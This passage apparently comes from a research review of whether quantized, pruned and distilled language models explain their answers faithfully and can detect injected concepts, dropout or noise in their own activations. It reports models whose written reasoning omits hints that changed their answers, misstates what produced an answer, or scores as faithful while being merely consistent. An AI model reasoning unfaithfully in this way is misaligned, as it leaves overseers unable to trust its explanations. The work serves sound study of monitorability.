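Wang and colleagues compared six models with 8-bit and 4-bit copies made using GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes. The models were Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion. The researchers got prose explanations by telling each model to think step by step before answering. For the counterfactual examples, they had it pick out an input's key words before editing the input. The five datasets covered logical relations between sentences (eSNLI), health claims (HealthFC), commonsense questions (ECQA), news topics (AG News) and film reviews (IMDb).

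They applied two tests to the prose explanations. The *biasing-features* test adds a hint to the prompt. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates it with the question of whether 3! equals 3 or 6. A model that normally answers 6 may, when given the hint "Suggested answer is (A)", where A is 3, generate an argument that 3! = 3. If the explanation doesn't mention the hint, it is unfaithful, because the hint changed the answer.

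Parcalabescu and Frank's *CC-SHAP* doesn't require a hint. It hides random sets of input words to estimate how much each word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two lists of contributions by cosine similarity. Suppose a model calls a "funny, charming film" good, and "funny" contributes 0.8 to the answer and "charming" 0.2. The score is 1 if their contributions to the explanation are also 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.47 if they are reversed. The lowest possible score is −1.

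To check counterfactual examples, Wang and colleagues used a self-consistency test from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024). In one example, Llama 2 70B judged that a biology graduate was not a good fit for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would make it say yes, it changed the degree to computer science. The researchers gave it the edited résumé in a new conversation and it said yes, so the edit passed. In the original conversation, the model might have said yes only because they had just asked for an edit with that effect.

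### Small averages and large outliers

Wang and colleagues report that faithfulness fell by an average of 3.9 percent for prose explanations and 1.5 percent for counterfactual examples. They also report a 3.4 percent fall for prose explanations on the biasing-features test, which matches the average fall in percentage points across their published scores. The table lists those scores by model, averaged over datasets and quantized copies.

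| Model | Change in biasing-features score (points) | Change in CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −10.2 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | −5.7 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | −3.0 | −0.17 |

A single copy accounts for more than half of the average fall on the biasing-features test. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5 14B dropped from 90.0 to 41.8 percent on eSNLI, from 94.3 to 49.4 on HealthFC and from 88.8 to 30.6 on ECQA. Without it, the average fall across all models would be 1.6 points instead of 3.4.

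This copy's accuracy on eSNLI rose from 69.5 to 78.5 percent and its CC-SHAP score from 0.819 to 0.895, so it was not simply broken. It may have become more likely to follow hints. An explanation fails the biasing-features test only if the hint changes the answer, so a model that ignores every hint gets a perfect score even if its explanations never mention them. A copy that follows more hints will score lower even if it mentions them as often as before, and the published scores do not separate following more hints from mentioning them less often.

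*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model acknowledged using a hint, counting only cases where it had switched to the suggested answer. Qwen2.5 7B scored at most 0.04 out of 1 on CommonsenseQA, the dataset on which ECQA is based. The same model scored 87.2 percent on ECQA in the study by Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different hints, but the higher score probably reflects resistance to hints more than candor about them.

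The 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama 3 70B had the largest fall in CC-SHAP on eSNLI, from 0.741 to 0.278, but its biasing-features score fell only from 87.0 to 83.4 percent. The two tests therefore give conflicting results for both outliers. Parcalabescu and Frank also found that different tests gave different results for the same models and data. Results also conflict when developers train a model to write shorter reasoning instead of compressing its network. According to *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), such training mostly made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's answers on related inputs, but models acknowledged biasing factors about as often as before.

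Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models better preserve faithfulness under quantization. Their scores support this for Llama 3 on the biasing-features test, but on CC-SHAP the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score fell more than any other model's.

The biasing-features score improved after quantization in 23 of 84 comparisons. The largest gain was from 61.6 to 69.6 percent, for the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy of Llama 3 8B on ECQA, but that copy's score fell from 84.3 to 64.0 percent on HealthFC. Wang and colleagues suggest that quantization may sometimes discard spurious correlations, but did not test this. On average, 8.5 percent of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful and 4.7 percent went the other way, so the net change was smaller than the total number of changes, as it was for accuracy.

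The published results show no general decline for counterfactual examples. Averaged over all quantized copies, the share of edits that reversed the verdict rose by 0.2 percentage points on eSNLI and 1.6 on AG News, and fell by 2.9 on IMDb. Poor explanations can also pass this check. On IMDb, the GPTQ copies of the Qwen2.5 models reversed the verdict 86 to 90 percent of the time, but they made as many word changes as the review had words. The original models' changes equalled 21 to 47 percent of the review's word count. Rewriting an entire review easily reverses the verdict but does not show which words mattered.

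### Ratings by people and by other models

Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations from three of the Qwen2.5 models on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trustworthiness was 3.42 for the original models' prose explanations and 3.05 for the quantized copies'. For counterfactual examples, it fell from 3.90 to 3.16. They describe the largest decline as 8.5 percent, but these averages imply larger ones. Exceptions included the 4-bit GPTQ copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, whose prose was rated more coherent than the original's.

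Three language models rated the same explanations, and their scores did not correlate significantly with people's. In one case, people rated the original 72-billion-parameter model's counterfactual examples as more trustworthy than those of its AWQ copy (4.30 against 3.40), while DeepSeek-R1 rated them as less trustworthy (2.20 against 3.27). The evidence of disagreement is weaker for prose explanations, where the highest correlation was 0.51. With only 12 model versions to compare, a correlation of that size could be real or due to chance.

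People's ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, which may have little to do with how faithful it is. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1 is clear, coherent and correct as arithmetic, so a rater who could not see inside the network would have no reason to give it a low rating.

### What the scores leave open

That account would probably pass the three automatic tests too, even though the network never carried a 1. The answer and the explanation both depend on 36 and 59, so the CC-SHAP score should be high. If asked for a small edit that makes the sum 96, the model could change 59 to 60 and pass the self-consistency check. If it ignored a wrong hint, it would pass the biasing-features test.

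Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a network might use different parameters to answer and to explain. Madsen and colleagues likewise note that a model could pass their check by imitating people well both when classifying a text and when editing one.

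A steady faithfulness score also does not show whether a model's explanations change when its reasons do. Suppose a model and its 4-bit copy both explain their answers faithfully 90 percent of the time. Quantization may have left the reasons for their answers unchanged, in which case the explanations should stay the same. It may have changed the reasons, and the explanations may have changed to match. Or it may have changed the reasons in ways the test cannot detect. Wang and colleagues found that 79.4 percent of explanations passed the biasing-features test both before and after quantization, but they did not measure how many of the reasons had changed.

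### How to test whether explanations track a change

A direct test needs questions that the original model and its quantized copy answer the same way for different reasons. Suppose both call a "funny, charming film" good, but hiding one word at a time shows that the original depended mostly on "funny" and the copy mostly on "charming". After each version answered, researchers would ask it which word mattered most.

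Let S_XY be the share of questions on which the word named by version X is the word that version Y depended on, with O for the original and C for the copy. A tracking score is then

T = ½[(S_OO + S_CC) − (S_OC + S_CO)].

If both versions always name the same words, S_OO equals S_CO and S_CC equals S_OC, so T is zero. If each version always names the word it depended on, and these words differ, T is 1. An ordinary faithfulness rate cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't compare the words one version names with the words the other depended on.

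Rounding might still change the answer's reasons and the explanation separately, which would be causal bypassing. To check for this, researchers could use the copy's 4-bit weights to produce the answer, then switch to the original 16-bit weights for the explanation while keeping the activations stored for the earlier tokens. In the sham run, the 16-bit weights would produce both. Since the preceding text and the weights producing the explanation would be the same in both runs, any difference between the explanations would have to come from the stored activations. Asking for a random word from the review would show whether those activations make "charming" more likely in any reply.

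This would test whether explanations reflect which inputs matter. To test whether they also reflect the mechanism, researchers would need to intervene as was done with the journal citation, and then ask the model for an explanation.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measure unfaithfulness in longer reasoning. For each written step, they separate the earlier steps that logically support it from the rest, then estimate how strongly the model's probabilities depend on each group. The unfaithful share is D₁/(D₁ + D₂), where D₂ is the dependence on supporting steps and D₁ is the additional dependence on the other steps. The measure responded as expected when they planted hidden dependence. They did not study compressed models, but comparing this share in an original model and its compressed copy would show whether compression makes written reasoning a less complete account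 of what the model relies on.

### Pruned models and very low precision

No published study appears to have tested whether pruned models explain their own answers faithfully. Tropeano and colleagues tested explanations from two outside methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which rank input words by their effect on a model's output. One of their measures, *comprehensiveness*, is the average drop in the model's confidence when they remove the highest-ranked words. A high value means the ranking found words the model depended on.

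Comprehensiveness could change a great deal while accuracy hardly moved. The table shows Llama 3 8B on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, using LIME.

| Attention layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.384 |
| 1 | 82.0% | 0.088 |
| 4 | 82.2% | 0.342 |

Removing one layer cut comprehensiveness by more than three quarters, and removing three more nearly restored it. Pruning may have changed how the model used the words, or only how its confidence changed when text was missing. Either way, the results suggest where to look for questions that a model and its pruned copy answer the same way for different reasons. The rankings' agreement with the words people marked as relevant stayed fairly stable, which is another sign that explanations can be plausible without being faithful.

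Wang and colleagues did not test precisions below 4 bits. Research on the reasoning that models write at those lower precisions has mostly measured its form. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that reasoning length was nearly unchanged with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, while a 3-bit AWQ copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote about twice as much on a coding benchmark and solved 4.5 percent of the problems instead of 17.5 percent. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks length, loops and the position of the first answer in 2-bit models. These changes, like the loops in pruned models, are visible in the text but do not show whether the stated reasons are the real ones.

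### Written reasoning in distilled models

There is more evidence about distilled models. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested three student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, three ordinary instruction-tuned models, and two models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. They used two hints, a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer and an answer hidden in formatting data at the start of the question. The table shows the range of scores, out of a maximum of 1, for acknowledging a hint that had changed the model's answer.

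| Models | Professor's opinion | Hidden answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Distilled | 0.33–0.51 | 0.00–0.41 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.40–0.42 | 0.33–0.72 |

The distilled students acknowledged the professor about as often as the models trained by reinforcement learning, but the two smaller students almost never acknowledged the hidden answer, scoring 0.07 or less. They may have learned to comment on a user's suggestions without learning to report influences in general. Small models may also be influenced by formatting data without representing it clearly enough to mention it. The study did not include the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, so it cannot show whether the students inherited this pattern.

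An explanation that omits the hint may still help to produce the answer. In the smaller distilled students, confidence in the suggested answer often rose during reasoning that never mentioned the suggestion. Distilled students changed their first answer after reasoning in 65 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for instruction-tuned models. Poor first answers probably explain part of this gap. On CommonsenseQA, the students were right only 19 to 20 percent of the time before reasoning, about what guessing among the five options would give.

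In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a larger teacher model to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers. Its accuracy rose from 49.0 to 52.4 percent after this distillation. The researchers then changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer. Among questions the model had first answered correctly, it kept the old answer 20.1 percent of the time before distillation and 35.8 percent afterwards. The share of claims in its responses that the paper supported fell from 69.8 to 57.0 percent.

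The increase was largest where the untrained student had already favored the old answer without seeing the paper. This suggests that distillation made some answers depend more on what the student already favored and less on the evidence it was given. Claims about a paper are not self-reports, and the study did not examine activations, but a student that gives the paper as its reason for such an answer misdescribes what produced it. However, when the researchers showed the teacher the passage that settled each question, the student kept the old answer only 14.8 percent of the time, and the paper supported 76.0 percent of its claims.

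The teacher model's reasoning may itself be a poor account of how it reached an answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared students trained on reasoning that a model wrote with and without seeing the correct answer. When the model saw the answer, it tended to state it early instead of deriving it, and students trained on that reasoning scored 16.2 points lower on MATH-500. Checking the final answers could not detect the problem, because both kinds of reasoning ended with the correct answer.

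A student model may acquire some of its teacher's processing along with its words, but the evidence is slight. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter teacher and compared which sentences received most attention in each model. Agreement rose by 0.04 to 0.08 on all four measures, but it was already as high as 0.70 before training. Two models can also attend to the same sentences and compute different things from them, so the student's explanations could match the teacher's more closely than its mechanisms do.

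## Reports of ablated, noisy or steered activations

Rounding alters the whole network at once, so it is hard to tell which change made a quantized model describe itself differently. Researchers avoid this problem when they alter activations while the model runs, because they choose the layer, the tokens and the strength. They can also repeat the test without the alteration as a control, and let the network process the question normally.

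A model that cannot report a strong, sudden change to its activations is unlikely to report the slight, permanent change that quantization causes. The results so far conflict. Eight models in one study could tell which of two sentences had been disturbed, often perfectly, but eight models in another could not tell whether anything had been altered.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey tested Anthropic's Claude models by adding vectors for concepts to the residual stream. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into the network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before that question and continued through the reply.

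A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to detect an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met all four conditions in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey saw no false alarms in 100 runs of the production models without an injection.

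Weak injections usually went unreported, while very strong ones led to garbled text or replies entirely about the concept. Some replies showed the vector's influence without reporting it. With a vector for "ocean", for example, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Random vectors were less effective than concept vectors at producing reports. The model reported none until they were as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength, and then in only 9 of 100 trials.

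### Dropout and noise on one sentence

A concept vector has a meaning, so it can push a model toward particular words. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by using random disturbances in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. *Dropout*, a technique from training, sets each activation to zero with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, the activations (2, −1, 4, 1) might become (4, 0, 0, 2). *Gaussian noise* adds a random number to each activation, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

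Both leave the average value of an activation unchanged, but they spread it differently. For an activation x, the variance is

x²p/(1 − p) for dropout, and σ² for Gaussian noise.

Dropout therefore disturbs large activations most and leaves zeros alone, while noise disturbs all activations equally.

The researchers applied one or the other to the outputs of the attention and MLP components in every layer, but only at the tokens of one sentence. In the first experiment, the prompt contained two copies of the same sentence, and the model had to say which copy they had disturbed. Since the copies were identical, the model could not infer the answer from the text. At suitable strengths, all eight models, which had 8 to 36 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of around 80 percent or more, and most reached 100 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

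Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the disturbance simply drew models toward the disturbed sentence whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences on different topics and asked, for example, which was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer half the time, so a model that always picked it would have scored 50 percent. Every model scored above 95 percent over a range of strengths at which it could also locate the disturbance. For Qwen3-32B, this range ran from 18 to 54 percent dropout. Most models also did not assign the disturbed sentence a lower probability than the undisturbed one, so they were not just choosing the less likely text.

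In the second experiment, the prompt contained one sentence and the model had to say whether anyone had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6 percent of the time. At the strongest settings, most models answered "yes" at least 66 percent of the time with dropout and 95.9 percent with noise. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B did less well.

### How far dropout resembles pruning

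Dropout is similar to pruning because both set numbers to zero, but dropout is temporary. It is closest to structured pruning. If a component computes its outputs as y = Wa, setting one output to zero for every token has the same effect as permanently removing one row of W.

Pruning differs from dropout because it removes the same weights every time, whereas dropout zeroes a new random set of activations for each token. Pruning therefore fits the formula given earlier for rounding, W̃x = Wx + Ex, where E now contains the removed weights with their signs reversed. Pruning errors have an average direction that repeats across prompts, while dropout errors average to zero in the layer where they arise. A network could therefore learn to recognize one kind of error but not the other.

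Engineers who prune a network try to remove the weights that matter least, but dropout is as likely to delete a large activation as a small one. Pruning 30 percent of a network's weights may therefore do less damage than dropping 30 percent of its activations.

Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the activations for one sentence and let an intact network process the question. The main difference with pruning is that a pruned network has no undisturbed text to compare against. The study is therefore good evidence that models can report some damage to their activations, but only weak evidence that they could report having been pruned.

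### A null result in eight models

Ferrara reached the opposite conclusion with eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model questions from twelve benchmarks and altered the residual stream at layer 16 while the model processed them. Before answering each question, the model had to report whether its computation had changed. In three of the models, Ferrara also altered attention heads and learned features at layers from 8 to 31. Learned features are directions that a separate network has found in a model's activations.

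The table shows how well different signals separated altered runs from shams. Chance is 0.5, or 50 percent, in every row.

| Signal | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no report, 11,216 pairs of runs | 2 | AUROC 0.5007 |
| Yes-or-no report, including heads and features, 1,113 pairs | 3 | AUROC 0.5036 |
| Linear probe at layer 16 | 2 | 95.8% and 75.0% correct |
| Report by a model trained for the task | 1 | AUROC near 1.0 |
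| Stated confidence in the report | 1 | AUROC 0.647 |

The comparison across all eight models was much smaller, with 508 pairs, and gave a pooled d′ of 0.000.

Two models show why the reports were uninformative. Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9 percent of altered runs but also in 89.5 percent of sham runs. Both models' activations nevertheless contained information about whether a run had been altered. A probe reading layers 20 and 24 classified all 48 test examples correctly, so this information did not fade on its way to the output.

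The change did show in Qwen2.5 7B's stated confidence. When the model said that nothing had changed, its confidence averaged 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Lower confidence was appropriate in the altered runs because the answer was wrong. However, Ferrara selected this result as the largest of eight without correcting for multiple comparisons. Ferrara also compared confidence only between altered and sham runs, so the model might become less confident under any disturbance.

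The trained model, a copy of Qwen2.5 7B with a LoRA adapter, learned from 400 random directions and then answered correctly in 100 altered runs with new directions and 100 sham runs. All the alterations were at layer 16 and affected the first three tokens, so the result shows that training can teach a model to report one kind of change. The adapter that Izawa and colleagues trained on bit widths also worked perfectly until they changed the rounding method.

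Ferrara's study has gaps that limit its null result. The most important is that the random disturbances were supposed to do as much damage as the real alterations, but the two matched well only in Qwen2.5 7B. Ferrara measured damage as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after, which gave 0.231 against 0.234 for that model. In Mistral 7B, the random disturbances did about 40 percent more damage than the real alterations. For the other six models, Ferrara fixed only the length of the random vector.

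These control runs are also weak evidence that some models can detect a disturbance. GLM-4 9B reported a change in 38 percent of runs with a random disturbance, 6.7 percent of runs with the intended alteration, and 4 of 88 sham runs. Its reports therefore separated random disturbances from shams fairly well, but missed the intended alteration. Phi-4 also reported changes more often under random disturbances (58 percent) than under the intended alterations (29.5 percent). Ferrara reads this as a response to disturbance in general. Without unrelated questions for comparison, it could also be that random disturbances made the models more likely to say "yes" to any question.

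Missing data also makes the pooled estimate, which is close to zero, less certain than its very narrow bounds suggest. Two of the eight models failed to give a usable answer in roughly 80 percent of trials or more. In the largest data set, counting unusable answers as no evidence of a change, instead of excluding them, moved d′ from +0.004 to −0.12.

Ferrara also could not estimate how much detection would remain at very weak doses, because there was no detection to begin with.

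### A drift toward "yes"

The simplest objection to the positive results is that disturbing a network makes it say "yes" more often. Hahami and colleagues showed this in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected concept vectors at one sentence, asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and measured how much the score for "yes" rose relative to "no", compared with an uninjected baseline. By this measure, the model seemed to detect up to 97.3 percent of injections.

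They then repeated the injections but asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting in layer 0, the score for "yes" rose by 3.19 units on the question about injections and by 3.22 on the factual questions. The two increases had a correlation of 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength, so the apparent detection was entirely a drift toward "yes".

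The drift was also too weak to change the typical answer from "no" to "yes". "Yes" started 3.96 units behind "no", so a rise of 3.19 would increase its share of the two words' combined probability from about 2 to 32 percent.

Other researchers have looked for the same drift toward "yes" and mostly not found it. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, and the share of "yes" answers did not rise. Fornasiere and colleagues asked questions such as whether a disturbed English sentence was in French, and no model answered "yes" more than 17.1 percent of the time.

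Obvious facts may be too easy a control, though, because even a strong push toward "yes" may not change an answer the model is sure of. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, therefore used absurd questions that resemble the question about injected thoughts. While injecting concepts into Qwen3-235B, they asked the model whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, or whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With strong injections at the layer where its detection rate was highest, the model answered "yes" to the first question 29 percent of the time and to the second 16.3 percent. It answered "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than to either absurd question.

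At many other layers, the model was just as likely to say that someone had injected a thought into a different model. Lederman and Mahowald treat those layers as evidence of bias and base their case for detection on the rest. Their result suggests that the model does detect some injections, but that the raw detection rate is inflated.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) addressed another version of the objection, that an injection still active during the question might distort the answer directly. They injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking the question. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the model could detect the injection only from the activations stored for that text.

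When the prompt only asked about an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 percent without one and 0.3 percent with one. When the prompt also explained how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 0.8 and 39.9 percent. Random noise of the same length as the concept vectors had almost no effect, and the probability of "yes" to questions with obvious answers changed by less than 0.2 percentage points. But for questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, it changed by up to 25.8 points. In some conditions, this change was larger than for the question about injections, so part of the effect may come from the model's uncertainty.

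### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model may detect an anomaly without identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent replies, the share reporting an injection varied by layer, peaking at 53.9 percent for Qwen and 31.7 percent for Llama. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time, and Llama at most 12.9 percent. Neither model falsely reported an injection in the sham runs (30 with Qwen and 50 with Llama).

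When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the correct concept, they should have guessed related ones instead, such as "toast" for "bread".

Two further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the injected concept. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially after injections in the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models first detect an anomaly, and that continued injection then makes them more likely to say the right word.

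Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model's answers carried more information about which concept was injected. They again removed the injection before asking the model to pick the concept from a shuffled, numbered list of nine. Steering toward "death" does not favor any number, so it could not produce the right answer directly. They measured success by mutual information, which is 0 bits for guessing and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, for perfect identification. The highest value was 1.66 bits, roughly equivalent to narrowing nine options to three. The model never identified two of the concepts, cats and bread.

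The researchers got this result by converting the residual stream into token scores at layer 62 of 64. Some of the information disappeared in the last two layers, so the model's actual answers contained less of it. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings may show only that the effects of an injection persist, not that the model recognizes them.

Tests with random disturbances also suggest a little knowledge of content. Fornasiere and colleagues asked models whether a sentence had undergone dropout or noise. Most did poorly, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B improved as either disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly favored the word "dropout" and identified noise only 14.5 percent of the time at the highest strength. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise up to 86.7 percent of the time. None of 50 pairs of control labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate",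 produced the same pattern. These two models seem to connect the disturbances, at least weakly, to the meanings of the words.

A compressed model that detected a change without identifying it would correctly report that something had changed but could only guess at the bit width. Its reports would still track the compression, but only coarsely.

### Internal changes and unusual prompts

A model might report anything unusual, including unusual text, rather than injections specifically. Singh and colleagues tested this with the "gaslight" condition described earlier, in which the prompt told models they were obsessed with a concept. In a version where models could report only an injected thought or no disturbance, and so couldn't report a strange prompt, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on ordinary injections and shams but often labeled the gaslight runs as injections.

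When the researchers added that option, the models still failed. Llama 3.1 70B did about as well as guessing and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly chose "no disturbance". The models' earlier success could therefore have come from sensitivity to any irregularity.

Lindsey partly answers this with another experiment, which injected an unrelated concept at the tokens of a sentence as the model read it. The model could often name the injected concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still repeat the sentence when asked. All the Claude models did better than chance, so the injection did not simply make them misread the text. But Lindsey asked about thoughts and text separately, whereas Singh and colleagues asked models to tell the two apart themselves.

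The objection matters less for compression. When an original model and its 4-bit copy receive the same prompt, any irregularity in the text affects both. A general sense that something is unusual could therefore still make their reports differ. In everyday use, that sense would be an unreliable sign of damage, because a strange prompt could make an unaltered model report damage too.

### Why the results conflict

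Model size cannot explain the main disagreement, because the studies got different results from some of the same models. Llama 3.1 8B located disturbed sentences well in the experiments of both Fornasiere and colleagues and Hahami and colleagues, but had an AUROC of 0.482 in Ferrara's. Qwen3-14B located them perfectly when Fornasiere and colleagues supplied the beginning of the answer and read the next token. Ferrara asked for a structured reply and had to exclude the same model, because its reasoning used up the length limit, leaving only 5 of 384 replies usable.

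Size does matter among small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested whether six models could identify which of five sentences had a concept injected into it. At their best settings, the 1B Llama model did no better than the 20 percent expected from guessing, while the 3B and 8B models reached about 65 and 88 percent. In a harder version with ten sentences, training on injected concepts raised the 1B model's accuracy from 9.6 to 60.6 percent, averaged over layers and injection strengths, so it was not too small to learn the task.

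Question format is a better explanation. Hahami and colleagues found no detection in Llama 3.1 8B beyond the drift toward "yes", but they also gave the model two tasks in which a general push toward "yes" cannot help. It identified which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88 percent accuracy, and which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy.

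Part of the difference between formats may come from a high threshold for answering "yes". Suppose a disturbance raises an internal signal by one standard deviation, so that d′ = 1. A model that compares the signal at two sentences and picks the larger one will be right with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76 percent. If the model must instead answer yes or no, and says "yes" only when the signal exceeds a threshold that 1 percent of sham runs exceed, it will detect Φ(1 − 2.33), or 9 percent, of the disturbances, and its answers will have an AUROC of 0.54. If only one sham run in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, the AUROC falls to 0.50, although the signal is as strong as before.

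Lindsey's results fit a cautious threshold for answering "yes". Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. Even at that rate, a 20 percent hit rate would give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.04. Ferrara's results for Qwen2.5 7B fit the same explanation, since the model always answered "no" but its confidence varied.

Olmo 3.1 32B provides more direct evidence, because Fornasiere and colleagues could test it at several stages of training. The base model located disturbed sentences almost perfectly but answered the yes-or-no question at chance. After training on example conversations, it said "yes" more often as the disturbance grew stronger. Later training to prefer some answers over others made it say "no" more often to any question without a clear answer, including whether a coin had landed on heads. Its accuracy at locating disturbances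 stayed above 95 percent.

Caution cannot fully explain this, because Hahami and colleagues compared the scores for "yes" and "no" rather than the final answers, and even a slight response to the injection should have shown up in those scores. Both of their formats also left the rest of the prompt undisturbed, so a contrast within the prompt is not enough unless the question makes the model use it. Llama 3.1 8B seems able to point to a disturbed passage without connecting the disturbance to the word "yes".

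The wording of the prompt also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. The explanation of transformers helped the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested, but it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. The Qwen model did best when a long passage of meaningless filler came before a vague question about whether some concept seemed salient. A null result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a general inability.

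Models fail to report some alterations because the alterations are too weak, but this does not explain every failure. In the yes-or-no experiment of Fornasiere and colleagues, the weakest disturbances produced barely more "yes" answers than no disturbance. Ferrara tested most models at only one strength, so some alterations may have been too weak for the models to detect. That is unlikely for Qwen2.5 7B, because its next-token probabilities changed considerably.

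The layer may matter more for small models. Llama 3.1 8B located injections well when they were made in its first few layers, but its accuracy fell to chance by about layer 8. Ferrara altered that model at layer 16, so the positive and negative results for it could both be correct. Lindsey's best layer was much deeper, so this limit may not apply to large models.

### From one sentence to the whole network

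None of these studies altered a network permanently, and Fornasiere and colleagues list quantization among the interventions still to try. Because dropout resembles structured pruning, researchers could move from one to the other in small steps. They could choose a fixed set of component outputs, set them to zero at every token of one sentence, and ask the model whether anyone had disturbed it. They could then extend the change to half the prompt, the whole prompt, and finally the question and the answer. At the last step, the network would behave exactly like one with the corresponding rows of weights removed.

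If correct reports disappeared only when no undisturbed text was left, the model would have relied on the contrast between disturbed and undisturbed text. Damage to the model's ability to report would be the more likely cause if they disappeared when the change extended to the question.

The same approach would work for rounding. Researchers could process one of two identical sentences with the 4-bit weights and everything else with the 16-bit originals, then ask the model which sentence was processed differently. If the model could identify the rounded sentence but could not report its precision when fully quantized, the effect of rounding would be detectable. The model would then be failing either because it had nothing unrounded for comparison or because quantization had damaged the readout.

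## Reports of mood and pain after steering

Random noise has no meaning, so a model can report little about it except that something changed. Researchers have also steered models along directions named after everyday states, such as happiness and pain. Models' numerical ratings of happiness change under this steering, but models almost never name pain when steered along the pain direction, even when the steering changes their behavior.

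In these studies, a *state* is how far a model's activations lie along a direction. Researchers find the direction by comparing activations for two kinds of text, such as happy and sad replies, and name it after the difference. A high score on a "wellbeing" direction does not show that the model feels anything, because a network has to distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text to predict the next word, including the words of fictional characters.

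### Mood ratings in conversation

In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four pairs of opposites: happy and sad (wellbeing), interested and bored (interest), focused and distracted (focus), and impulsive and planning (impulsivity). To find the direction for each pair, they had Llama 3.2 3B answer 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad.

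They then had another model play the user in 40 conversations of ten turns each, on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, they copied the conversation and added a request for the model to rate, for example, how happy it was from 0 to 9. They compared this rating with the probe score of the model's previous reply. The ratings never entered the original conversation, so they could not influence later ratings.

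When the model always gave its most probable digit, the ratings collapsed to an average of 1.1 to 3.9 different values, depending on the concept. Picking digits at random according to their probabilities helped only moderately. Martorell and Bianchi therefore calculated a probability-weighted rating,

E = Σᵢ i × P(i),

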